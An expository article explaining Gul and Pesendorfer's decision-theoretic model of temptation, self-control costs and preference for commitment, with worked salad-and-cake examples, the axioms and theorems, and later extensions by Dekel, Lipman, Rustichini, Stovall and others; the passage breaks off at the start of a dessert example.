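# Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation: menu preferences, self-control costs and the value of commitment

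## Why an agent might prefer a smaller menu

In decision theory, an agent has a preference for commitment if she strictly prefers some part of a set of options to the whole set. For example, she might rather have lunch at a place that serves only salad than at one that also serves cake. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer traced this preference to temptation. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), they described an agent who knows in the morning that she will crave an unhealthy dish at noon. She can avoid the dish or resist it once it is in front of her.

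The model has two periods. In period 1 the agent chooses a menu, a set of options, and in period 2 she picks one option from it and consumes it. Let *s* stand for salad and *c* for cake. The possible menus are then {s}, {c} and {s,c}. A singleton menu, which has only one option, leaves her nothing to decide later, so choosing {s} in the morning commits her to salad at noon. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) treat any action that affects what the agent can do afterwards as a choice of menu, so putting money into an account that blocks withdrawals counts as one.

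An agent's choice of menu can reveal a temptation that the later choice from the menu hides. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, imagine a person who struggles to limit his calories. If a restaurant serves a rich meal, he orders it, just as someone who simply enjoys rich meals would. Only the choice of restaurant distinguishes them, because the person who struggles avoids places that serve such food and the other has no reason to.

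### Three rankings of the same menus

Suppose the agent strictly prefers {s} to {c}, meaning that she would choose the salad if she had to commit to one dish. The symbol ≻ denotes strict preference and ∼ denotes indifference. If the menu with both dishes is no better than {s} and no worse than {c}, there are three possible rankings of the menus.

- {s} ∼ {s,c} ≻ {c}. The cake does not tempt her. She expects to eat salad either way, and the cake's presence costs her nothing.
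- {s} ≻ {s,c} ∼ {c}. She expects to give in. The menu with both dishes is worth no more to her than cake alone, because cake is what she will eat.
- {s} ≻ {s,c} ≻ {c}. She expects to resist, at a cost. She will eat the salad, which makes {s,c} better than {c}, but holding out against the cake is unpleasant, which makes it worse than {s}.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, define a temptation as an option whose availability makes the agent worse off. The agent's strict preference for {s} over {s,c} therefore shows that the cake is a temptation. An observer can identify a temptation by offering the agent the three menus and watching which she takes, without asking about cravings.

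The rankings reveal how the agent, in period 1, expects to behave later, and she may be wrong. *Preference for Commitment* (Dean 2022) gives the example of people who sign up for gym memberships and then do not use them. The models here mostly assume that the agent is sophisticated, meaning she correctly foresees her later choices. If she ranks {s,c} above {c} and then always orders the cake, Lipman and Pesendorfer call this self-deception, because she valued having the salad available although she was never going to eat it. An agent who is unsure whether she will give in could also rank {s,c} strictly between {s} and {c} without exerting any self-control, which complicates attempts to measure self-control.

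An agent can also want fewer options for reasons other than temptation. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) includes regret as another motive, an idea that goes back to a 2008 model by Todd Sarver. A diner may dislike finding out afterwards that she ordered the wrong dish, and a shorter menu gives her less to regret. Dekel and colleagues concede that behaviour can be consistent with temptation without proving that the agent felt any.

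Commitment and self-control happen at different times. The agent commits in period 1 by choosing a menu without cake, and exercises self-control in period 2 by choosing something other than the most tempting option on her menu. Gul and Pesendorfer observe that most earlier writers used "self-control" as another word for commitment. In Gul and Pesendorfer's sense, an agent who has excluded cake from her menu needs no self-control with respect to cake. People often use both commitment and self-control at one meal, as when a diner picks a vegetarian restaurant to avoid a hamburger and then has to resist an unhealthy dessert there.

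### Why a standard agent never wants fewer options

The second and third rankings are puzzling because the usual theory of choice excludes them. A standard agent has one utility function *u*, chooses the best option on whatever menu she has, and values the menu by that option:

U(A) = max u(x), taken over all x in A.

Dean explains that an extra option cannot hurt such an agent, because she takes it if she likes it better than everything already on the menu and otherwise ignores it. If *u* is higher for salad than for cake, then U({s,c}) = U({s}), and only the first of the three rankings is possible. In general, if a standard agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, adding B's options to A makes no difference to her.

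Some people choose to have fewer options. Lipman and Pesendorfer report a 2009 experiment by Casari in which subjects chose between $100 sooner and $110 later. About 65% reversed their choice depending on how far off both payments were. When Casari offered these subjects a chance to commit to the later payment, 61.5% accepted if it was free and 17.9% if it cost $2. In a 2006 field study, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered customers a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a chosen date or amount was reached. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, and 28.8% opened one. The free choices in Casari's experiment are weaker evidence of a preference for commitment, since an indifferent subject might also accept. Indifference is a less likely explanation for the minorities who paid $2 or accepted a restriction on their savings without extra interest.

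Under the standard property, adding B to A neither helps nor harms the agent. Economists had already allowed that it could help her before Gul and Pesendorfer allowed that it could harm her.

### Kreps and the value of keeping options open

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents who rank menus, which are sets of options from which they will later choose one. He required every menu to be at least as good as each of its subsets, but allowed the union of two menus to be strictly better than either. The natural reason is that the agent does not yet know what she will want. Suppose she must rank menus of salad (s) and cake (c), and thinks two moods are equally likely. In one, salad is worth 4 to her and cake is worth 0; in the other, the values are reversed. A menu with only one of the options is worth 2 on average, while {s,c} is worth 4 because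 she can choose after she learns her mood.

A wish to commit can lead an agent to prefer a smaller menu, whereas in Kreps's theory of preference for flexibility a larger menu is never worse. Gul and Pesendorfer nevertheless took their object of study from Kreps, who treated a decision today as a choice among menus for tomorrow. He had shown how to learn about an agent's view of her own future from the choices she makes now. Dekel and colleagues credit Gul and Pesendorfer with being the first to use this method to study temptation, which meant dropping the requirement that larger menus be at least as good as smaller ones.

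### Strotz and the agent who changes her mind

An older explanation of commitment comes from R. H. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with the lines in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up. Strotz asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan for spending over time will keep to it, even if nothing unexpected happens. He answered that she generally will not, because of how she discounts future pleasures. If the weight she gives them falls at a constant rate with distance in time, she compares 1957 with 1958 the same way in 1956 as in 1957, and she will keep to the plan. If the weight falls in any other way, the comparison changes as the dates approach.

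Suppose an agent is choosing between cake and salad for lunch. Cake gives a pleasure of 6 at once, and salad gives a benefit of 8 the next day. The agent gives weight 1 to today, 0.7 to tomorrow and 0.65 to the day after tomorrow. The evening before, cake is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and salad 0.65 × 8 = 5.2, so she plans to eat salad. At lunch, cake is worth 6 and salad 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so she orders cake. Economists call such a change of preference between planning and acting dynamic inconsistency.

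According to Strotz, an agent who foresees this has two strategies. She can precommit, by removing options or by arranging a penalty for her later self. His examples include Christmas Clubs, savings schemes that people joined despite low returns, and his own decision to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. If she cannot precommit, she can plan consistently and pick "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz thought precommitment would be even more common if uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities did not also make people willing to give something up to keep their options open, a motive that Kreps later studied on its own.

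Strotz wrote about paths of consumption over time, and later authors restated his consistent planning for menus. The restated version, the Strotz model, needs two utility functions. The commitment utility *u* gives the value of each option when it is the only one on the menu. The temptation utility *v* governs the choice in period 2. The agent foresees that choice and values the menu by what it will bring her:

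U(A) = max u(x), taken over those x in A for which v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in A.

A menu's value is the *u* of the option with the highest *v*. If several options tie for the highest *v*, the agent chooses the one with the highest *u*.

Sarver (2024), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, lecture notes that share the 2001 paper's title, works through a lunch with three dishes. With cake in place of his hamburger, the numbers are these:

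| | Salad | Chicken sandwich | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment utility *u* | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Temptation utility *v* | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A menu with only salad is worth 5 to the agent. A menu with salad and a sandwich is worth 4, because she will order the sandwich and the salad adds nothing. Any menu with cake is worth 1, whatever else it offers. She would therefore go out of her way to reach a restaurant without cake, even if it also served the sandwich.

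The model can explain a wish to commit, but it rules out the third ranking. The agent takes either the salad or the cake, and the menu {s,c} is worth exactly as much to her as the one she takes. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2005) bases its account of Strotz's agents on this feature. Cake she will not eat does her no harm, so she would give up nothing to remove a temptation she expects to resist.

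### Constant preferences and the harm done by uneaten cake

Gul and Pesendorfer propose that the agent's preferences stay the same from morning to noon and that options she does not choose can lower her utility. Suppose again that salad gives her a utility of 5 and cake 1, and that resisting the cake has a self-control cost of 3. Eating salad when cake is available then gives her 2. This is more than she would get from eating the cake, so she resists, and {s,c} falls strictly between {s} and {c}. If the self-control cost is 6 instead, resisting would leave her at −1, so she eats the cake, and {s,c} is worth 1, the same as {c}.

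Even in the second case she has not changed her mind, if we take her preferences to be over a dish together with the menu it came from. Gul and Pesendorfer make this point about liquid and illiquid assets in their 2005 paper, and it applies here too. Both in the morning and at noon, she ranks salad from {s} first, cake from {s,c} second and salad from {s,c} last. Strotz's agent changes her ranking, because in the morning she wants salad, whichever menu it comes from, and at noon she wants cake. An observer who saw her choose {s} one morning and order cake from {s,c} on another day could not tell which description was right.

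The two accounts differ when she would eat the salad anyway, because Gul and Pesendorfer's agent will still pay to have the cake removed. They apply this difference to asset markets. If tastes change, an asset that locks up savings is worth a premium only to someone whom the lock will stop from spending, but if temptation is costly to resist, it can be worth a premium to someone who would never have touched the money.

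The accounts also differ on welfare. Taking the cake away from Strotz's agent helps her morning self and hurts her noon self, and there is no obvious way to combine the two effects. The agent with constant preferences is better off without it. But this advantage depends on accepting the interpretation, and Sarver notes that this agent's behaviour is still dynamically inconsistent in the plain sense. She goes by *u* alone when she commits but also weighs temptation when she chooses at noon, so she can bind herself to salad on one day and order cake on the next. Her ranking of dishes and menus taken together stays constant, though.

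In Strotz's model only the order of the *v* values matters, but in Gul and Pesendorfer's their sizes matter too, because a self-control cost of 3 and a cost of 6 lead to different lunches. To give these sizes a meaning, Gul and Pesendorfer let every option be a lottery, which yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. Salad for certain is a lottery with probability 1 on salad. Suppose the agent is indifferent between committing to the sandwich and committing to a lottery with a three-quarters chance of salad and a one-quarter chance of cake. On a scale where salad is 5 and cake is 1, the sandwich must then be ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4. They took the idea of using menus of lotteries from an early version of a 2001 paper by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini. Such menus let them try to recover *u*, *v* and the cost of self-control from the ranking of menus alone, provided that ranking meets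 a few conditions. The distinctive condition, set betweenness, requires that {s,c} rank no higher than {s} and no lower than {c}.

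## The four axioms and the utility formula they yield

Gul and Pesendorfer place four conditions, or axioms, on how the agent ranks menus in period 1. Below, A, B and C are menus of lotteries, A ≽ B means she likes A at least as much as B, and A ∪ B is the menu that combines the options in A and B.

- Preference relation: the ranking is complete, so she can compare any two menus, and transitive, so A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C.
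- Continuity: the menus she likes at least as much as A form a closed set, and so do the menus she likes at most as much as A. Small changes to the options on a menu therefore never make its value jump.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then mixing both with the same menu C, in the same proportion, leaves the mixture with A strictly better.
- Set betweenness: if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

The first three axioms come from expected utility theory, the usual theory of choice among lotteries. Strotz's agent generally violates continuity. If salad and cake tempt her almost equally, a tiny change in the recipe can change which one she eats, causing a jump in the menu's value. A standard agent satisfies all four axioms, since for her A ≽ B implies A ∼ A ∪ B. Set betweenness is weaker than that property because it allows adding B's options to A to make the menu worse. It still doesn't allow the union to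 be better than both menus, so it excludes the preference for flexibility that Kreps studied.

### Mixing menus and the timing of uncertainty

To mix two menus in equal parts, take one option from each, form the lottery that gives either with probability one half, and repeat this for every pair. Suppose one restaurant serves salad and cake and another serves fish (*f*) and pie (*p*). Mixing {s,c} with {f,p} gives a menu of four lotteries:

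{½s + ½f, ½s + ½p, ½c + ½f, ½c + ½p}.

For any weight α between 0 and 1, the mixture αA + (1−α)C contains αx + (1−α)z for every x in A and z in C.

The usual argument for independence concerns a slightly different situation, in which a coin toss in the morning decides which restaurant the agent goes to, and she chooses from its menu at noon. If she prefers A to B, she should also prefer a toss between A and C to a toss between B and C, because the two gambles have the same result whenever the coin sends her to C.

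In the mixed menu, however, she orders before the coin is tossed. Dean treats the four lotteries as contingent plans, so choosing ½s + ½p means ordering "salad if heads, pie if tails". An agent who learns the result first can carry out the same plans, so both situations offer her the same chances of each dish. But she values them equally only if she does not care whether the uncertainty resolves before or after her choice. Gul and Pesendorfer's axiom combines the usual independence condition with this indifference.

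Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, spell out the further assumption that the agent expects her later preferences to obey independence too. If she would choose salad over cake, she must also expect to choose ½s + ½f over ½c + ½f. Otherwise, what she eats could depend on when the coin is tossed. They defend the axiom as a standard for a rational agent. It is a stronger assumption for someone who struggles with temptation, because she might find cake easier to refuse when it is only a possibility.

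### Why the union ranks in between

Gul and Pesendorfer derive set betweenness from the assumptions that an unchosen option never makes the agent better off and that only the most tempting option on the menu can make her worse off.

Suppose she would choose x from A ∪ B, and the most tempting option on that menu is y, where x is in A and y is in B. If she had only A, she could still choose x, and she would face no more temptation than with A ∪ B. So A ≽ A ∪ B. Let z be the option she would choose from B alone. She could also choose z from A ∪ B, and it would give her the same utility because y is the most tempting option on both menus. So A ∪ B ≽ B.

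If x and y are both in A, adding B changes neither her choice nor her strongest temptation, so A ∪ B is exactly as good as A. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might accumulate or vary at random, which would break the axiom, but they exclude these cases to stay close to the standard theory.

### The formula

Gul and Pesendorfer's Theorem 1 states that a ranking of menus satisfies the four axioms if and only if there are two functions, *u* and *v*, such that the agent ranks menus by

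U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where the first maximum is over all x in A and the second is over all y in A. Both functions are continuous and linear, so the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On a singleton menu the two *v* terms cancel, leaving U({x}) = u(x). This is why *u* is the commitment utility.

Let x* be the option with the highest u + v. The formula then becomes

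U(A) = u(x*) − [max v(y) − v(x*)].

The menu's utility is the commitment utility of x* minus the self-control cost. This cost is the temptation utility of the most tempting option minus that of x*. It is never negative, and it is zero when x* is the most tempting option.

Suppose the two dishes have these values:

| | Salad | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment utility *u* | 3 | 0 |
| Temptation utility *v* | 0 | 2 |
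| Sum *u* + *v* | 3 | 2 |

Salad has the higher sum, so the agent picks it and incurs a self-control cost of 2. The menus {s}, {s,c} and {c} are worth 3, 1 and 0. If v(c) rises to 4, cake has the higher sum, so she picks it and incurs no self-control cost. The menu {s,c} is then worth 4 − 4 = 0.

As v(c) rises from 0, the value of the menu {s,c} falls by the same amount until v(c) reaches 3, the difference in commitment utility between the dishes. Beyond that point she gives in and chooses c, and a stronger temptation doesn't lower the menu's value any further. The self-control cost is therefore greatest just before she gives in.

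She may also compromise. If v(c) stays at 4 and we add a sandwich with a commitment utility of 2 and a temptation utility of 3, the sandwich's sum is 5, against 3 for salad and 4 for cake. She picks the sandwich and incurs a self-control cost of 4 − 3 = 1. The menu with all three dishes is worth 2 − 1 = 1, more than {s,c}, because she can resist cake for the sandwich but not for salad.

Because *v* is linear, the self-control cost of resisting a lottery between salad and cake is proportional to the chance of cake. In the earlier example with v(c) = 2, replacing the cake with an even chance of salad or cake lowers the temptation utility to 1, so the cost of resisting falls from 2 to 1. Some later models drop this proportionality.

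### How the proof finds *u* and *v*

It is straightforward to check that the formula satisfies the axioms, but harder to construct *u* and *v* from the ranking of menus alone. The first three axioms yield a linear function U that represents the ranking, so the value of a mixture of two menus is the weighted average of their values. Gul and Pesendorfer then use the singleton menus to define *u*, setting u(x) = U({x}).

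To find *v*, they look for two options with {a} ≻ {a,b} ≻ {b}. The agent resists *b* but suffers from its presence, so any change in how tempting *b* is shows up in the value of {a,b}. They replace *b* with a lottery that gives some other option z with a small probability δ and *b* otherwise, and define

v(z) = [U({a,b}) − U({a, (1−δ)b + δz})] / δ.

In the example, {s,c} is worth 1. Suppose that replacing the cake with a lottery of 90% cake and 10% pie lowers the menu's value to 0.9. Pie is then (1 − 0.9)/0.1 = 1 unit more tempting than cake. If the lottery has 10% salad instead of pie, the menu's value rises to 1.2, so salad is 2 units less tempting than cake, as in the table. The definition sets the temptation utility of *b* to zero, which doesn't affect the results because U depends only on differences in *v*. The probability δ has to be small enough that the agent still resists, whatever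 z is. Gul and Pesendorfer show that this *v* is linear and that choosing a different *a* and *b* changes it only by a constant.

There may be no pair of options like *a* and *b*. If no option tempts the agent, the formula holds with v = 0. If every inferior option tempts her and she always gives in, it holds with v = −u, and each menu is worth as much as its worst option. If some inferior options tempt her and others don't, continuity implies that there is some pair at which she resists.

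The formula now holds for menus with two options. A lemma extends it to any finite menu:

U(A) = max over x in A of [min over y in A of U({x,y})].

Here x stands for the dish she will eat and y for the one that tempts her most. Call the right-hand side m, and let x* be an option that attains the maximum. Every pair {x*,y} is worth at least m, and the union of these pairs is A. By set betweenness, a union is never worse than its worst part, so A is worth at least m. Conversely, every x has some partner y such that {x,y} is worth at most m. The union of these pairs is also A, and a union is never better than its best part, so A is worth at most m.

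Every finite menu is therefore exactly as good as some subset of it with at most two options. In the lunch with three dishes, that subset is the sandwich and the cake, because the menu is worth 1 with or without the salad. Continuity then extends the formula to infinite menus.

### The unit of the self-control cost

A self-control cost of 2 would mean little if another choice of *v*, equally faithful to the agent's ranking, could make it 20. Gul and Pesendorfer's Theorem 4 excludes this. If (u, v) represents a regular preference with self-control, then (u′, v′) also represents it if and only if

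u′ = αu + β and v′ = αv + β′

for some constants with α > 0. The same α appears in both equations, so *u* and *v* share one scale, and the cost comes in units of commitment utility.

The example shows why. With v(c) = 2, the menu {s,c} is worth 1, the same as committing to a lottery with a one-third chance of salad and a two-thirds chance of cake. So resisting the cake is as bad for her as a two-thirds risk of having to eat it. Every pair of functions that represents her ranking must reproduce this indifference, so v(c) − v(s) must be two-thirds of u(s) − u(c). Doubling *u* therefore requires doubling *v*. For Strotz's agent, the two functions can be scaled separately, because only the order of the *v* values affects her choice.

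A preference is regular if the agent sometimes benefits from commitment but does not benefit at every menu whose options differ in value to her. This means that neither *u* nor *v* is constant, and *v* is not a straight-line function of *u*. When salad and cake are the only outcomes, *v* is always a straight-line function of *u*, so the theorem applies only if there is a third outcome, such as the sandwich.

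### From the menu to the meal

All four axioms concern how the agent ranks menus in the morning. This ranking does not establish what she chooses at noon, although the formula suggests that she picks the option with the highest u + v. Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, show that the same ranking fits an agent who sometimes gives in to temptation. With the numbers above, she would eat the cake with probability two-thirds and incur no self-control cost, and {s,c} would still be worth ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 0 = 1.

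To connect the two periods, Gul and Pesendorfer use the agent's ranking of dishes together with their menus, which they call an extended preference. The pair (A, x) stands for eating x from menu A. At noon the agent chooses the x that makes the best pair with her menu, and in the morning she values each menu by its best pair. An option y tempts x if she would rather eat x from {x} than from {x,y}. They assume three things about temptation:

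- T1: eating x from a menu is at least as good as eating x from a larger menu that contains it.
- T2: if y tempts x, then x does not tempt y.
- T3: adding y to a menu makes some choice from it worse only if y tempts every option already there.

Under T1, unchosen options never help. Together, T1 to T3 imply that the agent can rank options by how tempting they are and that, for a fixed choice, only the most tempting option matters. Theorem 5 replaces the informal derivation of set betweenness with a proof. The morning ranking satisfies set betweenness if the extended preference is complete and transitive and satisfies T1 to T3 and half of the continuity axiom.

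Theorems 6 and 7 also assume that the morning ranking has a (u, v) representation and that the option with the lowest commitment utility tempts nobody. If salad and cake are the only outcomes, the cake violates the second assumption, so there must be a worse option with no appeal, such as a burnt cake. Under these assumptions, for a regular preference, y tempts x exactly when v(y) > v(x), and an agent with self-control chooses at noon by maximizing u + v.

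Independence is essential to that result. T1 to T3 alone allow an agent whose susceptibility to temptation varies from dish to dish. She might choose only x from one menu and only y from another, even though both menus offer both dishes, so no single function could describe her choices.

Gul and Pesendorfer concede that no experiment can reveal all of the extended preference. If the agent eats salad, nobody can find out how she would rank eating one dish she left on the menu against eating another. Lipman and Pesendorfer follow a later approach, due to Jawwad Noor and Igor Kopylov, that uses only her morning ranking of menus and her noon ranking of options. A sophistication axiom links the two rankings by requiring that if adding an option to a menu makes the menu strictly better, that option is among her best choices at noon. Adding salad to {c} raises the menu's value from 0 to 1, so she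 has to eat the salad. Together with the other axioms, this implies that a self-control agent maximizes u + v, provided that extra options sometimes benefit her. If they never do, the axiom doesn't constrain what she eats.

The later approach gives the choice rule a firmer basis because both rankings concern choices that an observer can offer. But both approaches assume that she chooses at noon by a fixed ranking, which excludes Bénabou and Pycia's agent.

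Under this choice rule, three descriptions of self-control are equivalent (Theorem 2). The agent has self-control at a menu if the menu is the union of two others, one that she strictly prefers to it and one that she likes strictly less. Equivalently, nothing she would choose from the menu is among its most tempting options. The third description is that she strictly prefers some smaller menu from which she would make the same choices. At {s,c} with v(c) = 2, for example, she eats salad whether or not the cake is there, but removing the cake raises her utility by 2.

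### Comparing two agents

Gul and Pesendorfer also use *u* and *v* to compare people. Agent 1 has a greater preference for commitment than agent 2 if, at every menu where agent 2 would strictly prefer some part to the whole, agent 1 would too. For regular preferences, Theorem 8 states that this holds if and only if (u₂, γv₂) represents agent 2 for some γ > 0 and

u₂ = αu₁ + (1−α)v₁ and v₂ = βu₁ + (1−β)v₁,

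with α and β between 0 and 1. Agent 2's commitment and temptation utilities both lie between agent 1's, so they conflict less. One direction of the proof is short. If agent 1 has no use for commitment at some menu, then one option there has both the highest u₁ and the highest v₁. It must also have the highest weighted average of the two, so agent 2 has no use for commitment there either.

Agent 1 has more self-control than agent 2 if she exercises it at every menu where agent 2 does. Theorem 9 is the counterpart of Theorem 8 for this comparison, with *u* + *v* in place of *u*. An agent's preference for commitment depends on how far *v* is from *u*, while her self-control depends on how far *v* is from *u* + *v*, the function she maximizes when she later chooses from the menu.

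Because the two distances differ, the measures can vary separately. Doubling *v* while keeping *u* fixed does not change which options are best by *u* or by *v*, so the agent wants to commit at the same menus as before. But it raises the self-control cost of resisting temptation, so she gives in more often.

One person can also have more of both. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same commitment utility but different temptation utilities:

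| | Salad | Soup | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, both | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| *v*, Anna | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| *v*, Ben | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Ben's *v* is Anna's *u* plus twice her *v*, which places it between the two. His *u* + *v* is exactly twice hers, so they make the same choices from every menu. From a menu of salad and soup, both choose salad. The soup tempts Anna but not Ben, and removing it from the menu would raise her utility by 0.5. From a menu of salad and cake, both choose salad even though the cake tempts them. By Theorems 8 and 9, Anna has a greater preference for commitment and more self-control than Ben.

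Gul and Pesendorfer measure self-control by counting the occasions on which a person overcomes temptation, so someone who never feels tempted has none. Anna has more self-control than Ben in this sense even though they eat the same lunches, though in everyday speech "more self-control" might suggest that she behaves better.

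## Objections to the axioms and the models that relax them

### Two snacks can be worse than one

Set betweenness allows only the most tempting option on a menu to harm the agent. Dekel and colleagues object that this excludes common forms of temptation. Suppose a dieter wants to eat salad (broccoli in their version), and the restaurant may also serve cake, crisps (*k*) or both. She could easily have this ranking:

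{s} ≻ {s,c} ∼ {s,k} ≻ {s,c,k}.

Suppose that adding either of two snacks, c or k, to the menu {s} makes it worse, and that adding both makes it worse still. If {s,c} and {s,k} are equally good, these preferences violate set betweenness, which requires their union, {s,c,k}, to be as good as either.

She might rank the menus this way because she doesn't know which craving will strike. Dekel and colleagues give her one commitment utility and two temptation utilities:

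| | Salad | Cake | Crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment utility *u* | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Salty craving *v*₁ | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Sweet craving *v*₂ | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Each craving has probability one half, and a menu's value is the average of its values under the two cravings, each calculated with Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. At {s,c}, a salty craving does no harm, and she eats salad for a utility of 3. Under a sweet craving, *u* + *v*₂ is 5 for salad and 6 for cake, so she eats cake and gets 0. {s,c} is therefore worth 3/2, and so is {s,k}. With both snacks available, she gives in to whichever craving she has, so {s,c,k} is worth 0, while {s} is worth 3.

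She might also feel both cravings at once and find two snacks harder to resist than one. If the self-control costs add up, the cost of eating salad is 4 when one snack is available and 8 when both are. The values become 3, −1, −1 and −5. Dekel and colleagues point out that, oddly, if she eats the cake from {s,c,k}, she still incurs a self-control cost of 6 for not eating the crisps.

Gul and Pesendorfer knowingly set aside both cumulative and random temptation. They describe an agent who chooses *x* or *y* from {x,y}, *w* or *z* from {w,z}, and *x* or *z* from the menu of all four, in each case with even odds. If *x* and *z* are the good dishes, the combined menu is better than either smaller one, and if they are the bad dishes, it is worse than either. Both cases violate set betweenness. Gul and Pesendorfer wanted to stay close to the standard theory, which justifies the axiom as a simplification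 but not as a general description of tempted people.

People sometimes pay more for commitment than they turn out to need to, or find that their precautions were too weak. Dekel and colleagues argue that a tempted but otherwise rational agent would do neither unless she was uncertain about her temptations. Commitments can also interfere with each other. Locking money away to avoid overspending, for example, may make it easier to put off an expensive home repair.

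### Frozen yogurt as a compromise

Another of their examples involves salad (*s*), ice cream (*i*) and low-fat frozen yogurt (*y*). The dieter prefers {s,y} to {y}, because she may manage to eat the salad. She also prefers {s,i,y} to {s,i}, because yogurt would do less damage than ice cream if she gave in.

Gul and Pesendorfer's agent cannot have both preferences. She knows what will tempt her, so the first preference means she would choose salad over yogurt. She would then never eat yogurt when salad was available, so adding yogurt to {s,i} could only increase the temptation.

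Set betweenness alone does not exclude this pair of preferences, but together with independence it does. By independence, an equal mixture of {s,y} and {s,i,y} gets worse if {y} replaces {s,y}, or if {s,i} replaces {s,i,y}. Between them, the two worse mixtures contain every lottery in the original. The only one that might seem to be missing combines salad from the first menu with yogurt from the second, but this is the same lottery as yogurt from the first and salad from the second. The original mixture is therefore the union of the two worse mixtures and is better than both, which violates set betweenness.

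Uncertainty about the strength of temptation makes the preferences possible. Dekel and colleagues use these utilities:

| | Salad | Ice cream | Frozen yogurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment utility *u* | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Temptation utility *v* | 0 | 8 | 6 |

With probability one half, the dieter feels no temptation and eats the dish with the highest *u*. Otherwise she behaves like Gul and Pesendorfer's agent. With {s,y}, she gets 6 from salad when she isn't tempted and 4 from yogurt when she is. The average is 5, which beats the 4 she gets from {y}. With {s,i}, she gets 6 or 0, an average of 3. If the restaurant adds yogurt to {s,i}, she eats it when tempted and gets 4 − 2 = 2 after a self-control cost of 2, so the menu is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4. Dekel and colleagues report a value of 5 for this menu, but their utilities give 4. The ranking is the same either way.

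### Replacing set betweenness

To cover these cases, Dekel and colleagues keep the other three axioms and add a technical condition, which ensures that finitely many options determine the value of any menu. They replace set betweenness with two axioms:

- Desire for commitment: every menu A contains some option *x* with {x} ≽ A.
- Approximate improvements are chosen: suppose that adding *x* to A, or adding options arbitrarily close to *x*, makes A strictly better. Take any part A′ of A whose best option *a* satisfies {a} ≻ {x}. Then {a} ≻ A′ ∪ {x}.

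Under the first axiom, the agent never values flexibility for its own sake. The second rests on the idea that an option can improve a menu only if she might choose it. If adding yogurt improves the menu {s,i}, she must expect to eat yogurt sometimes when salad is available. Since she would rather commit to salad, she must strictly prefer {s} to both {s,i,y} and {s,y}. Dekel and colleagues present this idea as an interpretation and mention exceptions, such as a very unappealing dessert that helps a dieter concentrate on the healthy dishes.

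With these axioms, the agent ranks menus by

U(A) = Σᵢ qᵢ max [u(x) − cᵢ(x,A)],

where the maximum is over all *x* in A. Here qᵢ is the probability of state *i*, in which one or more temptations strike. The cost cᵢ(x,A) adds up, over the temptations in that state, the highest temptation utility on the menu minus that of *x*. The commitment utility *u* is the same in every state, so she is never unsure which dish is best for her. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is the case with one state and one temptation.

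Set betweenness requires that if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B (the first half) and A ∪ B ≽ B (the second half). An agent who satisfies only the first half, along with the other axioms, knows her temptations in advance but may face several at once. If she satisfies only the second half and has a desire for commitment, she faces a single temptation of uncertain strength, as in the yogurt example.

Stovall (2010), in *Multiple Temptations*, studies an agent who faces one temptation at a time but doesn't know which, as with the salty and sweet cravings. The agent wants to exclude the worst dish from her menu and include a better one. Stovall proved a conjecture by Dekel and colleagues that a weaker form of set betweenness characterizes this case. The weaker axiom applies only when every option in A is at least as good a commitment as every option in B. It doesn't restrict the union of {s,c} and {s,k},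 because the cake in the first menu is worse than the salad in the second.

This generality makes the agent's later behaviour harder to infer. Stovall (2014), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, gives an example in which two descriptions fit the same ranking of menus. Two temptations are equally likely in the first description but have probabilities of one third and two thirds in the second, where their strengths change to compensate. The menu ranking identifies only the product of a temptation's probability and its strength, and the two descriptions predict different choices at noon. Stovall recovers the probabilities by adding an earlier period, in which the agent ranks sets of menus. She can then value learning which temptation is coming before she picks a menu.

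### Guilt and pride

An agent who gives in may also feel guilty. In the earlier example with *v*(c) = 4, she eats the cake from {s,c} and gets 0, the same as from {c}. If guilt over passing up the salad lowers her utility by 0.5, {s,c} is worth −0.5. She then prefers a menu with only cake to one that also offers salad, and her ranking {s} ≻ {c} ≻ {s,c} violates set betweenness. Igor Kopylov's 2012 model of perfectionism allows for this kind of guilt.

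Dekel and colleagues' general formula also permits this ranking, but Stovall's does not, because his agent incurs no self-control cost when she gives in to the only temptation she feels. Pride is harder to accommodate. A dieter who always eats yogurt might prefer {i,y} to {y} because she can feel virtuous about refusing the ice cream. No single dish on {i,y} is as good as the menu itself, which violates the desire-for-commitment axiom. Dekel and colleagues suspect that modeling such feelings properly would need a different class of models.

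### When resisting gets harder at the margin

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, independence makes the self-control cost proportional to the temptation utility that the agent gives up. Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, suggest that small acts of resistance may be disproportionately easy and large ones disproportionately hard. Their agent values a menu by

U(A) = max [u(x) − φ(max v(y) − v(x))],

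where φ is an increasing convex function, so each further unit of resistance costs at least as much as the one before.

Consider a dieter choosing a dessert, with these illustrative utilities:

| | No dessert | Small slice | Large slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment utility *u* | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Temptation utility *v* | 0 | 2 | 4 |

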